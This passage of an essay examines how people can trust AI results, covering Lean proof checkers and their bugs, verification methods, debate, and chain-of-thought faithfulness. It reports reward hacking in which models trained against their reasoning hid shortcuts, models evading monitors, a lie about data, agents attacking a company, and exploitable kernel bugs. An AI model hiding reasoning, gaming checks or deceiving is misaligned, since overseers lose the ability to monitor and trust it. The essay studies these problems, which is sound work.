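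Several checkers besides Lean's own kernel accepted the exported proof. Nanoda, which is written in a different programming language, took 28 minutes, and con-leche took just over three. An older copy of con-leche couldn't read one kind of definition in the proof, and a third checker, lean4lean, reached its time limit on five files but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports that he repeated the main checks separately. He later checked Sernau's compact edition, which six kernels accepted.

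The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof, and the evidence justifies that confidence. A fault would have had to get past several programs, run by different people on different machines. Few published theorems have been checked so thoroughly, and an expert reading a long proof can easily miss a mistake. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page proof of the same result by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that an expert had been reading Masullo's proof for months. Within about eight hours, people using AI models had reported problems in it.

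Tymoczko could still say that confidence in Alpöge's proof is partly empirical, since it depends on computers having worked properly, and that Sutherland and Rubinstein were in effect replicating an experiment. But the other Martians had only Simon's word, whereas nobody has to trust Claude, because every step is available for anyone to check. This doesn't settle what such a proof is worth before people can explain it.

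### When the checker is wrong

Proof checkers can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof even though it was invalid.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, describes the bug. When the kernel processed a certain kind of definition nested inside another, it built a simpler version. The simpler version left out any part that the definition didn't use, so the kernel never checked that part. An author could hide an invalid expression there and get the kernel to accept a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers posted a fix one hour after receiving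 the report.

More worryingly, Kumar's disproof also passed nanoda. Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel had missed, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug that let the hidden expression through. Nanoda's developer had fixed that bug about a week earlier. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. According to Lean's (2026) notice about the kernel fix, Comparator would not have prevented the problem, because it relied on the kernel that had the bug.

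In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers are worth the trouble. He says he knows of no case in which one caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He prefers an older design in which the software can create a theorem only by applying approved rules, so it doesn't need to store a complete proof for another program to inspect. He acknowledges that Isabelle has also had bugs.

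Two days later, de Moura reported evidence for the other side. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI system to search Lean's kernel and found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. The mistakes turned up in a deliberate search rather than in a proof someone had put forward in earnest, so the evidence is only a partial answer to Paulson, but it shows that a second checker can catch errors the first one misses.

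Such bugs used to be rare. *Lean4Lean* says that nobody ever reported one in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, attributes the increase in 2026 to AI models becoming very good at finding them. Lean (2026) had announced a fix for another kernel bug, found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, three days before Kumar's disproof. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner had not seen an AI system do this without being asked.

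A false proof can also look valid because of a bug outside the kernel. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a fault in how Lean cuts up text to make it display a tick beside a nonsensical proof. The fault affected versions up to 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile Alpöge's code. This is a good reason to check an exported copy of a proof with software that doesn't share Lean's code, as Sutherland also did.

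Breitner's remedy was to prove that a checker is reliable. He supervised Claude in writing the checker, con-leche, and a proof that everything it accepts can be interpreted in set theory. If set theory is consistent, a contradiction can't be interpreted this way, so con-leche's method can't accept a proof of one. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the program could still go wrong if there were a bug in the software that compiles or runs it. Because the same bug is unlikely to affect versions in two programming languages, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language and proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same method.

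This reasoning is slightly circular, since Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and Claude helped write both con-leche and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But a false proof could survive because of this only if a kernel bug had invalidated the proof about con-leche, con-leche had a fault that Alpöge's code happened to exploit, and the other checkers also missed the error.

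### When the code proves something else

A correct Lean proof doesn't help much if it proves a different theorem from the one people care about. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which, by Buzzard's count, about 45% came with some Lean code. He found that for about 38 of 290 theorems with code, or 13%, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. Its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper, which Buzzard still considers impressive.

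The figures for this release can be confusing, probably because they count different things. Forty-five per cent of 722 is about 325, not 290, and Torres cites a report in *Quanta Magazine* of 377 results. If one result can take up several papers, 377 results could fill 722 papers, and about 325 papers with code could contain 290 separate main theorems. The 45% is also approximate. Whichever total one uses, more than half of the papers had no Lean code, and three of those have since been withdrawn because of a sign error that a formal check would probably have exposed.

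People can deal with this problem by reading the formal statement and running Comparator on it. Buzzard had no reason to expect the remaining proofs to fail his four tests, but for many of them nobody had yet run all four.

### When the written proof is different

Even if the Lean code proves the right theorem, the written argument beside it may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave a chatbot an incorrect proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The proof used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) = 1. The chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and produced a valid Lean proof.

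They found less obvious differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September 2026 the company announced solutions that "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time, and published a written proof and a Lean proof. One step in the written proof limits the size of a function and its first m derivatives (its rates of change, their rates of change, and so on) by using the first m + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean result is weaker because it needs the first m + 5 derivatives, and so assumes more about the second function. In another step, which concerns pressure in the fluid, both the limit and the argument for it differ.

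Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They do not say that the written proof is wrong, but argue that it needs the same scrutiny as any other. That will be difficult. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) see little doubt that OpenAI's solution is correct but describe the written version as "mostly incomprehensible". They also say that many of the formal and written versions in the October release differ in subtle or significant ways.

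Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can check, for every possible text, whether a formal proof follows the written one. Resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is in general even harder than the halting problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop. This result doesn't prevent people or AI systems from comparing a particular paper with its code.

*What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) describes such a comparison. One AI agent compared parts of Anthropic's code with the papers it was based on, and a second agent challenged the findings. The code followed the usual strategy but often proved only the special case it needed, or used a different definition. For instance, mathematicians call certain curves "modular" if they meet any of several equivalent geometric conditions. The Lean code instead requires two lists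 of numbers to agree, and Asher did not find a proof in the code that this implies the geometric conditions. None of the differences turned out to be a mathematical error.

Alpöge's proof didn't have this problem because there was no written version that could differ from the code, but anyone who writes one will face it. Differences like these don't affect whether the main theorem is true, but they matter to people who want to reuse part of the argument. A mathematician who needs the estimate with m + 4 derivatives, for example, can't rely on the Lean result with m + 5 and would have to check the written proof.

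## How can a result be checked when there is no formal proof?

Most of what AI systems produce doesn't come with a formal proof, and some of it, such as a weather forecast, couldn't have one. But people can often check an answer with far less work than it took to find it. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

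### Testing a product with coin flips

A more surprising example is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices A and B combines a row of A with a column of B. If both matrices are 1,000 by 1,000, the product has a million entries, and each takes 1,000 multiplications and 999 additions, so the ordinary method takes about two billion operations.

Suppose an AI system supplies a matrix C, and someone wants to know whether it equals the product of matrices A and B. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check this without repeating the multiplication.

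1. Flip a coin 1,000 times to make a list r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. This gives a list of 1,000 numbers.
3. Multiply C by r, and compare the two lists.

If C is right, the lists always agree, so any difference proves that C is wrong. If C is wrong, the lists may still agree by luck, but the chance of this is at most one half. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry that isn't zero, say Dⱼₖ, in row j and column k. The lists differ in place j by

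Dⱼₖ × rₖ + (terms that don't depend on rₖ).

Changing rₖ from 0 to 1 changes this sum by Dⱼₖ, so the sum can be zero for at most one of the two values. The coin flip for rₖ therefore exposes the mistake at least half the time.

Each round with new coin flips halves the risk again. After 20 rounds, the chance of missing a mistake is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million. A round takes about six million operations, so 20 rounds take about 120 million, a seventeenth of the number needed to multiply the matrices. For matrices a million wide, the ordinary method would take nearly 17,000 times as many operations as the test.

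The guarantee doesn't depend on how the system produced C. It holds even if someone designed the mistakes to escape detection, as long as they chose C before seeing the coin flips.

### Questioning a more powerful prover

Freivalds's test needs no help from whoever produced the answer, but an interactive proof does. In this method, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, a verifier with limited computing power questions a powerful prover that it has no reason to trust. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true statement (completeness), and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one (soundness).

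In a standard illustration, a person who can't tell red from green has two balls that look identical to them, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. To test this, the person puts the balls behind their back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A friend who can see the colours will always know. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

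The person ends up almost certain that the balls differ but still can't see the difference. People could test a machine-only concept in the same way, by drawing new cases at random from two groups and asking the system which group each came from. Consistently correct answers would show that the distinction is real without showing what it is.

Interactive proofs can handle much harder questions. As *State of the Art Report* (2023) recounts, Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that they exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A verifier that can question two provers separately can do still more, because it can compare their answers, as a detective does with two suspects. According to *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), this lets a verifier check exponentially long computations in a reasonable time. But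 these results show only that such proofs exist, and a prover might need far more computing power than any real machine has.

### Models that prove their own answers

A student can't tell from a model's 90% score on algebra tests whether its answer to a particular question is right. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) proposed training a model to give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verifier program. As a demonstration, they trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both.

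A claim about the greatest common divisor of two numbers can have a very short proof. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and a prover can point out that 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must therefore divide 6, so no common divisor can be greater than 6. The verifier only has to check that this equation holds and that 6 divides both numbers.

The researchers describe training such a model by having it imitate records of successful proofs, or by rewarding it whenever the verifier accepts one of its own attempts. Imitation is useful at the start because a model that never succeeds would never receive a reward.

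If the verifier accepts the model's answers on a share β of questions, and accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, then at least a share β − s of the model's answers are correct. More usefully, people can set aside any answer that the model fails to prove. Bad training would leave them with fewer proven answers, but it wouldn't make the verifier more likely to accept a wrong one. The protection comes from the verifier, so someone has to write one for each kind of question and show that it is sound.

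### Questions that lack such a test

Nobody can write such a verifier without a precise definition of a correct answer. For example, no calculation can settle whether an essay is fair or whether a new drug is safe.

Some tasks combine calculation with facts or judgements from outside. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) treats human judgement and the web as "oracles", sources that a program can consult but whose workings it can't inspect. Other researchers, cited in the paper, have proved that no efficient interactive proof covers every task of this kind. If any single answer from the oracle could change the outcome, the verifier may have to check every answer.

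Chen and colleagues show that a verifier needs only a few spot checks if a small share of wrong answers from the oracle would not change the outcome. This is often true of the majority opinion of many reviewers, but it may not be true of a legal contract, because one bad clause can ruin it.

Spot checks can also need more work than a full inspection. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider a person checking an AI-written conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements. If the schedule breaks only one, a randomly chosen check has a 1% chance of testing that requirement. The person carries out each check correctly at least 90% of the time, picks a fifth of the checks at random and follows hunches for the rest. To guarantee at most a 5% chance of accepting a faulty schedule, the person would have to make 1,663 checks in a row without finding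 a problem. Choosing every check at random reduces this to 332, but going through all 100 requirements once would be easier. Freivalds's test needs so few rounds because any mistake in the matrix, however small, shows up in at least half of the possible tests.

### Trusting a record of success

When people can't test an answer directly, they can check how often the system has been right before. Durán and Formanek (2019), in *Grounds for trust*, developed this idea for computer simulations and called it computational reliabilism. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable. People judge reliability from outside, by testing the program against data, seeing whether its results hold up under small changes, looking at its past successes and failures, and drawing on expert knowledge. *Black Boxes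 in Black Hole Imaging* notes that people can trust microscopes on similar grounds.

Durán also argues that seeing inside an algorithm isn't enough to justify believing its results. If a program classifies suspects as criminals on poor grounds, people who can follow every step still have no good reason to believe it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) applies the theory to people working with AI. It treats the team getting better results than either the person or the AI alone as one sign of reliability.

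Sometimes people don't need a record. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) argues that a network's opacity does no harm when its output only suggests where to look and people justify the resulting claim in some other way. The knot theorem is an example, because it rests on the mathematicians' proof. Opacity matters when people treat the output itself as a finding.

Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Biologists sometimes treat a predicted shape as a suggestion to test in the laboratory and sometimes rely on it as a fact.

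The case for relying on AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, comes largely from blind tests. Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP ask teams to predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can tailor a program to the answers. In the 2020 contest, according to John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind, AlphaFold's median error for the backbone of a protein was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. *From inference to prediction* (2026) credits AlphaFold with solving a 50-year-old problem.

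AlphaFold also gives each part of a structure a confidence score from 0 to 100. These scores are more useful than an average because they help a biologist decide which parts of a prediction to trust. However, *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) cites a 2024 study which found that even high-confidence predictions contain errors the scores don't reveal. The paper also describes a 2025 analysis of 74 structures from a family of receptors that many drugs act on. AlphaFold 3, a later version, got the overall shape of the receptors right but often misplaced the smaller molecules that attach to them.

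That result illustrates what philosophers call the generality problem for reliabilism. AlphaFold reliably predicts the shape of a receptor but not where a drug would sit in it, so its record justifies a prediction only if people know which past cases to compare that prediction with.

### When the record runs out

Weather forecasters can quickly build up a record of a model's accuracy, because they find out within days whether a forecast was right. Agence France-Presse reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. In September the meteorologist Michael Lowry reported that the model had predicted the paths of that season's storms better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% for five-day forecasts. This record gives forecasters good reason to use the model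 even if nobody can fully explain its predictions.

A good average score can hide failures on rare events. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from the data used to train an AI weather model. The model then forecast category 5 storms as much weaker ones. It did better when the data included strong storms from a different ocean. The experiment involved one older model, but it shows how a system can do well on ordinary cases and still fail without warning on extreme ones.

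A long run of successes may not reveal a system's weakness. If a system fails in one case out of a thousand, it has about a 61% chance of getting through 500 independent cases without failing. A record of successes is also little evidence of how the system will perform under conditions the record doesn't include, such as a hospital's new equipment, until people have checked enough cases under those conditions.

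### Letting two models argue

A track record is also hard to build when people can't tell whether past answers were right. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. They hoped that a judge who couldn't find the answer alone could still recognise a flaw when the opposing system points it out.

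Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps. Each says what the result was after 512 steps. If they disagree about that too, the dispute is about the first half; otherwise it is about the second. After ten halvings, the judge has only one step to check.

Most arguments don't divide so neatly. Chen and colleagues point out that debate also assumes the two systems are equally able and one is truthful. Irving and colleagues hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one, but a dishonest debater might build a long argument whose flaw is too hard for anyone to find.

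Experiments with human judges have been moderately encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people with differing prior beliefs judged claims about COVID-19 and were right 70.1% of the time after debates. AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people took part in five experiments on little-known technologies. The researchers arranged for about half to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one answer, right or wrong, and people could question it, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

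The 16-point gain looks large partly because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. The two groups' final scores differ by only nine points, which could be chance because each group had fewer than 100 people (as the percentages imply). Combining several people's judgements, with each vote weighted by the person's stated confidence, worked better and raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

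Carro and colleagues also ran something close to a transfer test, in which one group read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. The group was right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. Debate may help people choose the right answer without teaching them much about the subject.

Among AI judges, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

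Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible explanation. They had one model solve programming problems or logic puzzles and a critic agree or disagree with the solution. Adding the critic helped a weaker judge in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. Judges in these pairings accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one good independent critique may provide most of the benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

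### When the better speaker wins

The most serious objection to debate is that judges may reward persuasiveness instead of truth. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with detective stories that had known culprits. Two language models accused different suspects, and each of 369 people read one debate and chose which suspect was guilty. In most debates, either the model accusing the real culprit or its opponent used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or repeated appeals to an early piece of information.

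The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). People who correctly identified the side using a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing a trick may protect people, or people may look harder for tricks on the side they already disbelieve. The researchers kept only the debates in which a trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

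People were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the difference could be due to two of the stories being easier than the others.

Persuasion becomes a bigger problem when developers use the judge's verdicts to train a model, because training strengthens whatever wins the judge's approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. When the same model also acted as a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and stayed near its peak much longer. Accuracy reached 77.3% when the model was trained with the correct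 answers.

In early runs, however, the critiques became much longer, and the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training would probably end in such tricks unless developers restrict the players. The researchers could detect the problem because the mathematics questions had known answers, which developers wouldn't have for the questions where they most need debate.

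### Training models to write checkable answers

Developers can also train models to write solutions that are easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method with three roles. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it accepted. The researchers repeated the training in rounds so that the verifier learned to reject the sneaky prover's newest wrong solutions.

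People then checked solutions under time pressure. As the provers' training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. So a small program can stand in for human readers during training, but the same method can teach a model to write more convincing mistakes. A developer would release only the helpful prover, and would need to be sure that it hadn't learned any of the sneaky prover's behavior.

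Making solutions easier to check can also make them less accurate. This loss of accuracy is known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid it by leaving the original model unchanged and training a second one to translate its solutions into a checkable form. Accuracy didn't fall, and the solutions seemed easier to check, but the researchers haven't yet tested this with people. A translated solution could be good evidence that an answer is right even if the original model found it in a completely different way.

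## Do a system's own explanations show how it reached its result?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, reads like a record of how the model reached its result, and people sometimes have to use it as one. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to one expert cited in Fortune (2026), reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the few ways to piece together what had happened.

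An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the result. People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, because an unfaithful one can still be clear, plausible and even correct about its subject.

### What the text can leave out

There is a good reason to expect some faithfulness. Few people could multiply 8,734 by 6,892 in their heads, to take an example from *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* (2026), but it is easy on paper:

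- 8,734 × 6,000 = 52,404,000
- 8,734 × 800 = 6,987,200
- 8,734 × 90 = 786,060
- 8,734 × 2 = 17,468

These add up to 60,194,728. Similarly, a language model can carry out only a limited number of operations in a row before it writes each token, so it has to write out intermediate results when a calculation is long enough.

However, a model can do a lot of computation before it produces each token. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only those that would take about six minutes or less. A chain of thought could therefore leave out a lot of reasoning.

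A model may also settle on an answer first and write the reasons afterwards. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who planted hints in questions and applied probes to models' internal numbers before the models had written any reasoning. The probes predicted whether a model would use the hint as accurately as another language model did after reading the entire chain of thought. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a finding by Boppana and colleagues that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Reasons written afterwards can still be true. A mathematician who guesses a result can later write a valid proof of it, though the proof doesn't record how the mathematician came to the guess.

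### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test whether a model's explanation is faithful by asking it the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C when given the hint, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. Researchers also have to allow for some switches that would have happened anyway, because a model's answers can vary between attempts.

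In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints it had used in only 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. The two studies used different questions, hints and scoring methods, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

The marking alone can make a large difference to the results. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) used a language model to mark whether each text mentioned the hint. Only 36% of the texts the model marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it missed 69% of all the texts that mentioned it.

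Which text people read also matters. In *Lie to Me*, the model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints 93.0% of the time in its reasoning but 0.0% of the time in its final answers, so someone who saw only the answers would not have known that the hints played any part.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that an explanation can leave out the hint without being unfaithful. As the researchers collected more explanations for the same question, the chance that at least one mentioned the hint rose sharply for the professor's opinion but hardly at all for hints hidden in black squares or in data attached to the question. The paper concludes that the hint probably shapes the reasoning every time, even though the model only sometimes mentions it. For example, the professor's opinion might make a model look harder for evidence for C, and that evidence might then really lead it to C.

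This is a fair objection to calling every omission a fabrication. But the missing part is what a reader needs to tell whether C is the model's own conclusion or the professor's.

### Changing the written steps

Researchers can also alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In the multiplication above, they could replace 6,987,200 with 6,887,200 and let the model continue. If its answer falls by exactly 100,000, it is using that line. If the answer stays the same, the model may have computed it another way, or it may have corrected the error without writing the correction down. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic introduced several such tests in 2023, including cutting the reasoning short and asking for an answer straight away.

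*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) planted errors in this way and found that the difficulty of a task affects whether the model's answer depends on its written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites similar evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. So the reasoning may be most informative on the hardest problems, though which problems are hard changes as models improve.

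The steps that look important to a reader aren't always the ones that affect the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* mentions a proposal by Levy and colleagues to treat a chain of thought as an "externalized computational state". On this view, a chain of thought is more like scratch paper than an explanation written for the reader, so it can be essential to a calculation and still explain it badly.

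Developers may be able to make models rely more on the reasoning they write. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems with hints, 75% of which were correct, so a model could score about 75% just by copying the hints. Several changes to the training method made the written reasoning more faithful, as measured partly by how often models mentioned the hint and how often they followed a wrong one. Both the training and the test were much easier than they would be for an open scientific question, because arithmetic has known answers.

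### Google's training accident

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, explains why a chain of thought might be honest by default. If developers reward only the outcome and not the reasoning, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning. OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to avoid pressure to make it look good.

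Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which that protection was missing and a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a high score without doing the task properly, as when a program recognises a test and prints the expected answer.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect using a small training run that was not part of any production model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61% during training. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

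If these figures all describe the same set of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. So the drop in suspicious words was much larger than the drop in shortcuts that the model mentioned.

Google also examined a comparable run after removing the reasoning from view. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the omissions. The model need not have planned to leave them out, because training reinforces whatever earns a higher score, and taking a shortcut without mentioning it avoided the penalty.

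This was one small run, but it fits earlier work. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* that a weaker model, GPT-4o, could read a stronger model's reasoning and catch it taking shortcuts. Penalising the stronger model for the shortcuts GPT-4o caught helped at first. Under heavier training, the model kept taking shortcuts but stopped revealing them in its reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the same mistake elsewhere.

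The same problem could arise if developers rewarded reasoning for being clear or convincing. Training a second model to write the readable version, as in the work on the legibility tax, avoids rewarding the reasoning itself for those qualities.

### Is reasoning text becoming less readable?

Some reasoning text is already hard to read. *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* describes a published example, close to gibberish, that OpenAI's o3 wrote as it decided to lie about scientific data. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Jose, who examined 14 reasoning models and found that many, though not Claude, produced illegible passages and then a readable answer. The illegible passages sometimes contributed to the answer. In one test, accuracy fell by 53% when a model had to answer using only the legible parts.

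The counter-evidence comes mostly from developers. OpenAI has described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", while warning that this may not last. Its safety report on GPT-6 Astra found no sign that the model was hiding meaning in ordinary-looking text, although the model could evade monitors when researchers told it to. Newer models also aren't always better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, still scores higher than current models on a test of this ability.

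There is better evidence that the text is becoming less complete. Pachocki says that OpenAI's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing", partly because models have become much smarter without it. He also says that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and that this reasoning increasingly blends with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers do have to supervise those messages. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI, 2026) likewise finds that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

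A dispute in September 2026 was about this hidden part. Several safety researchers were alarmed by reports that Astra passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before writing each token. Raschka replied that this adds hidden computation but doesn't suppress the visible reasoning, and that making a model larger would have much the same effect. In a statement quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, Pachocki said the depth of Astra's computation, roughly the number of operations it can do in a row between tokens, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

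If so, Astra solves much harder problems than older models could without writing out its reasoning, and it does so without many more steps. The 40 minutes measure how long a student would need, but a model that recognises a familiar pattern may need far fewer steps. Both sides of the dispute wanted to keep models' reasoning readable. According to TNW (2026), both had contributed to *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues that called reading models' reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity".

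### Can a model teach people about itself?

People could question a model instead of reading its working. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose a conversation in which the model infers what a person knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help the person understand the model. The model would offer explanations without waiting for the right question.

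One of their examples is an imaginary chess tutor that combines AlphaZero with a language model. The tutor might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring. It could then give an unfamiliar chess concept a name, set puzzles about it and answer the player's questions, none of which was available to the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models "do not know why they behave as they do". They compare a model to a native speaker who forms perfect sentences but can't teach the grammar behind them. For instance, a model may not know that it handles long documents badly.

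A model can give a wrong account of how it reached a correct answer. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

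Kim and colleagues suggest that the person and the model could investigate the model's behaviour together. To test what the person had learned, the researchers would ask them to predict, for example, whether the chess concept applies to a new position, and then compare the prediction with the model's classification. This is a sensible safeguard because the test relies on what the model does, not on what it says about itself. If the model's description is wrong, the person's predictions should be less accurate. But a person could also predict well using a description that has little to do with the model's internal method. For example, someone who adds by carrying the 1 could predict every sum that Claude gets right, even though Claude uses a different method.

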